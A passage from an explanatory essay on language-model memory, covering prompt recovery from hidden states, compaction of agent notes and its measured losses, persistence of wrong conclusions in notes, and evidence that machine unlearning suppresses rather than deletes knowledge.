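3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because the researchers can construct weights that separate the two prompts.
4. Developers start training from random weights, and the chance of a random point landing exactly on a thin set is zero.
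5. An ordinary training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it doesn't squash a region with volume onto a thin set. The weights therefore still avoid a collision after any fixed number of steps.

There are only finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, so the same argument covers all of them together.

The theorem applies to prompts, which are sequences of separate tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) says that typical language models are not invertible in the strict sense because their components aren't one-to-one, but that statement concerns arbitrary numerical inputs, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Similarly, squaring is not one-to-one on all numbers, since 3 and −3 both give 9, but it is one-to-one on the positive whole numbers.

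Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same final state. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found none. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the most similar states and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

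They then recovered prompts from hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their program can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one gives the observed state, keeps that token and moves on to the second. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, a small model with about 50,000 possible tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with about 10^94 for testing whole prompts. The program recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, but it needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough in principle, but nobody has an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it.

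Maguire and colleagues used this kind of search in their proof. In their setting it could take longer than the age of the universe, but with a language model's hidden states it takes seconds.

### When the numbers are rounded

The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round numbers, so the guarantee doesn't hold for long prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state of the last token consists of 4,096 numbers. If the computer stores each in 16 bits, the state has 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a token chosen at random carries about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible sequences of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some sequences must share a state. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

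This count doesn't show that any two prompts people would actually write collide. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested that with samples drawn from 100,000 ordinary texts. No two prompts had the same final state at the usual precision or after each activation was rounded to 8 bits. After rounding to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the weights. That gives a slightly different model that still calculates its activations finely, whereas rounding the activations merges states that were close together.

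Even if no two prompts produce the same activations, a model can't necessarily use everything in its prompt. It can fail to answer a question about page 40 of a report even when someone could reconstruct the page word for word from its hidden states.

### Notes that replace notes

A model that works for hours on a task accumulates more text than it can read at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the record with a shorter version, often a summary that the model writes itself. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat this as a problem in rate-distortion theory, and they derive a limit on how well any such system can do:

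error rate ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

Here Y is the correct answer to a later question Q, H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question but not the text, B is the size of the notes in bits, and |Y| is the number of possible answers. Notes of B bits can reduce the uncertainty about the answer by at most B bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives a minimum error rate whenever uncertainty remains.

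If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely codes, H(Y|Q) is 10 bits. If the notes hold 4 bits, the error rate must be at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50%. This bound is loose, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 groups of codes, so the best strategy would be wrong more than 98% of the time. But the bound holds for any notes, whatever system writes them.

Notes also lose needed information because the system usually writes them before it knows the question. If a text contains twelve unrelated 10-bit codes, the system needs to store only 10 bits if it knows which code it will need, but 120 if it doesn't. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that not knowing the question adds roughly as many bits as the uncertainty about the question, here log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits. That is far too low for unrelated facts, since 10 bits of notes would hold less than one bit about each code on average.

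Two small experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. In the first, the researchers hid a fact in 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of filler and had the system discard part of its stored activations by one of six methods. The model always found the fact when it kept all the activations, but every method scored at or near zero when it kept less than about a quarter of them.

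In the second test, the model read a long document in pieces, with twelve facts spread through it. One version periodically replaced its notes with a new summary. The other kept every piece in an archive and fetched the relevant one when asked a question. The version with the archive recalled about 95% of the facts however often it had compacted. The version with summaries recalled between 33% and 56%, and did worst when it had compacted most often.

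Colaco and Lahjouji call this an equal-budget comparison, but the archive kept the whole document and the summaries didn't. The result mainly shows how much a system loses by throwing the original away. It is weaker evidence that each rewriting does further damage. The summaries lost at least 44% of the facts at every frequency, so much of the loss may have happened the first time a fact was summarized. A larger model would presumably write better summaries.

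Rewriting can also fail suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a model that rewrote all its notes of accumulated advice after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model solved 66.7% of its tasks. At the next step it rewrote them as 122 tokens, and its score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes at all. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse, and they avoid it by having the system add and edit separate items instead of rewriting everything. A DRAM refresh can't fail in this way, because the amplifier chooses between only two values, whereas a model asked to shorten its notes can write almost anything.

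### Seven notebooks and nine pens

Notes can also preserve an error after the evidence against it is gone. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) describes an order for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which costs $46. A planted mistake leads the model to accept $27 as the cost of the pens and $55 as the total. The system then carries only a short note into the next session, where someone tells the model that the cost of the pens was wrong but doesn't give the right figure.

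If the note says only that an order's total was $55, the model can't correct a wrong total, because many different orders cost $55. If the note lists the items and prices, the model can work out the total again, so a note of the same length is much more useful if it keeps the list. Adding extra words to the note that gave only the total didn't help, which shows that the note's content mattered and not its length.

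Kwon tested eight models, both with a wrong total in their notes and with an empty note. Four confidently repeated the wrong total, but answered that they didn't know when the note was empty. The other four declined to answer in both cases. When Kwon required those four to fill in a field, as software often does, they entered the wrong total from their notes 72–100% of the time. They never entered it when the note was empty.

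Kwon claims in the subtitle that a lossy memory is worse than an empty one, but that applies to notes that keep a wrong conclusion. A note with the right total would be useful. Kwon also built the notes from a template, so the experiment doesn't show how often real systems write notes with wrong conclusions. Telling the note-writing model to keep the source material let models recover the right answer 49–88% of the time when a weak model wrote the notes, and every time when one of the strongest models did. The instruction stops working when the source is too long for the note.

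### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Developers sometimes want a model to lose something it learned in training, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted text or dangerous instructions. Retraining a large model without the material costs too much, so they adjust the existing weights in a process called machine unlearning, for example by training the model to make the unwanted text less likely. *Position* (2026) argues that the term fits only if the result is practically equivalent to a model that never saw the material. Under this definition, if the material also helped the model learn a wider skill, the model must lose that skill too. Methods that preserve such a skill may still be useful, but the paper classes them as suppression or editing.

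Most tests suggest that current unlearning methods suppress information in a model rather than delete it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues used six methods on a model that had scored 78.9% on the text it was meant to forget. All six lowered the score. After brief retraining on the same text, the score usually came close to the original, reaching about 77% for two of the methods.

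Retraining a model on the forgotten text may partly teach it that text again, as a new shock may teach a rat a new fear. Training on unrelated text is a better test of whether any of the knowledge remains, because that text doesn't contain the answer. Xu and colleagues found that this also brought the knowledge back, though more slowly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise reports that models tend to recover the forgotten content after training on harmless data. A model that had never seen the content shouldn't recover it that way, so some trace must have survived the unlearning.

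Researchers can also look directly for traces of unlearned material inside a model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, used three versions of a model: the original, one that had gone through unlearning, and one trained without the unwanted material. They copied hidden states from each of the other two into the original while it predicted a fact from that material. If states from the model that never saw the material lower the original's score for the right answer by 2 points, and states from the unlearned model lower it by 0.5, then unlearning has removed a quarter of the knowledge at that layer that the model trained without the material lacks. The final score averages over the layers and runs from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for knowledge as absent as if the model had never seen the material.

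They compared this score with 19 other measures, and it was the best at separating models that had seen the material from models that hadn't. It also detected leftover knowledge in models that seemed to have forgotten the material. But it requires a version of the model trained without the material, which developers of large models can't afford to train. The tests used a model with only a billion weights.

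The same pattern appears in programs that classify images. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 unlearning methods to such programs and could restore most of the supposedly lost information. In most cases, the programs still detected the features of the forgotten category but no longer used them for the final decision.

When Xu and colleagues put models through many rounds of unlearning that made large changes to their weights, some of the loss became permanent, but the models also lost knowledge they were supposed to keep. The researchers found one case of forgetting that seemed both permanent and limited to the targeted knowledge. They write "seemingly" because further training might still revive the knowledge, even if every attempt so far has failed.

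### An interrupted write-back

Magnetic cores come closest to reconsolidation as Nader and colleagues first described it. Reading a core puts a stable record into a fragile state, and a second process has to store it again. If the power fails between the reading and the write-back, the machine loses the bit. Cores hold their magnetism without power, so the bits it wasn't reading survive, just as Nader's rats kept their fear if they received anisomycin without a reminder.

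Cores and rodent memories also differ. Reading a core always erases it, while many reminders leave a rat's memory stable. If the write-back fails, no cue can recover the core's old value, but blue light brought back fear in mice that had received anisomycin after a reminder. Engineers design the write-back to restore exactly the old value, whereas many researchers think that reconsolidation exists so that a memory can change.

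Compaction changes the record, and the new version can mix old content with whatever the model has learned since, as in the blue-basket experiments. But unlike reconsolidation, it happens when a system runs out of space, and reading the notes doesn't alter them. Interrupting compaction needn't destroy the old notes, because a program can keep them until it has finished the new ones. A system that also keeps an archive works more like the account Rugg and Renoult prefer, in which a new trace forms beside the old one.

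Many memories depend on the same weights in a language model, just as many depend on the same connections between neurons in a brain, so new training can damage old knowledge. But Doyère and colleagues found that in rats that feared two tones, a reminder of one could make that memory vulnerable to disruption without affecting the other. Language models have no such selectivity by default, because reciting a passage doesn't change the weights. The next round of training is no more likely to damage that passage than one the model hasn't produced for months.
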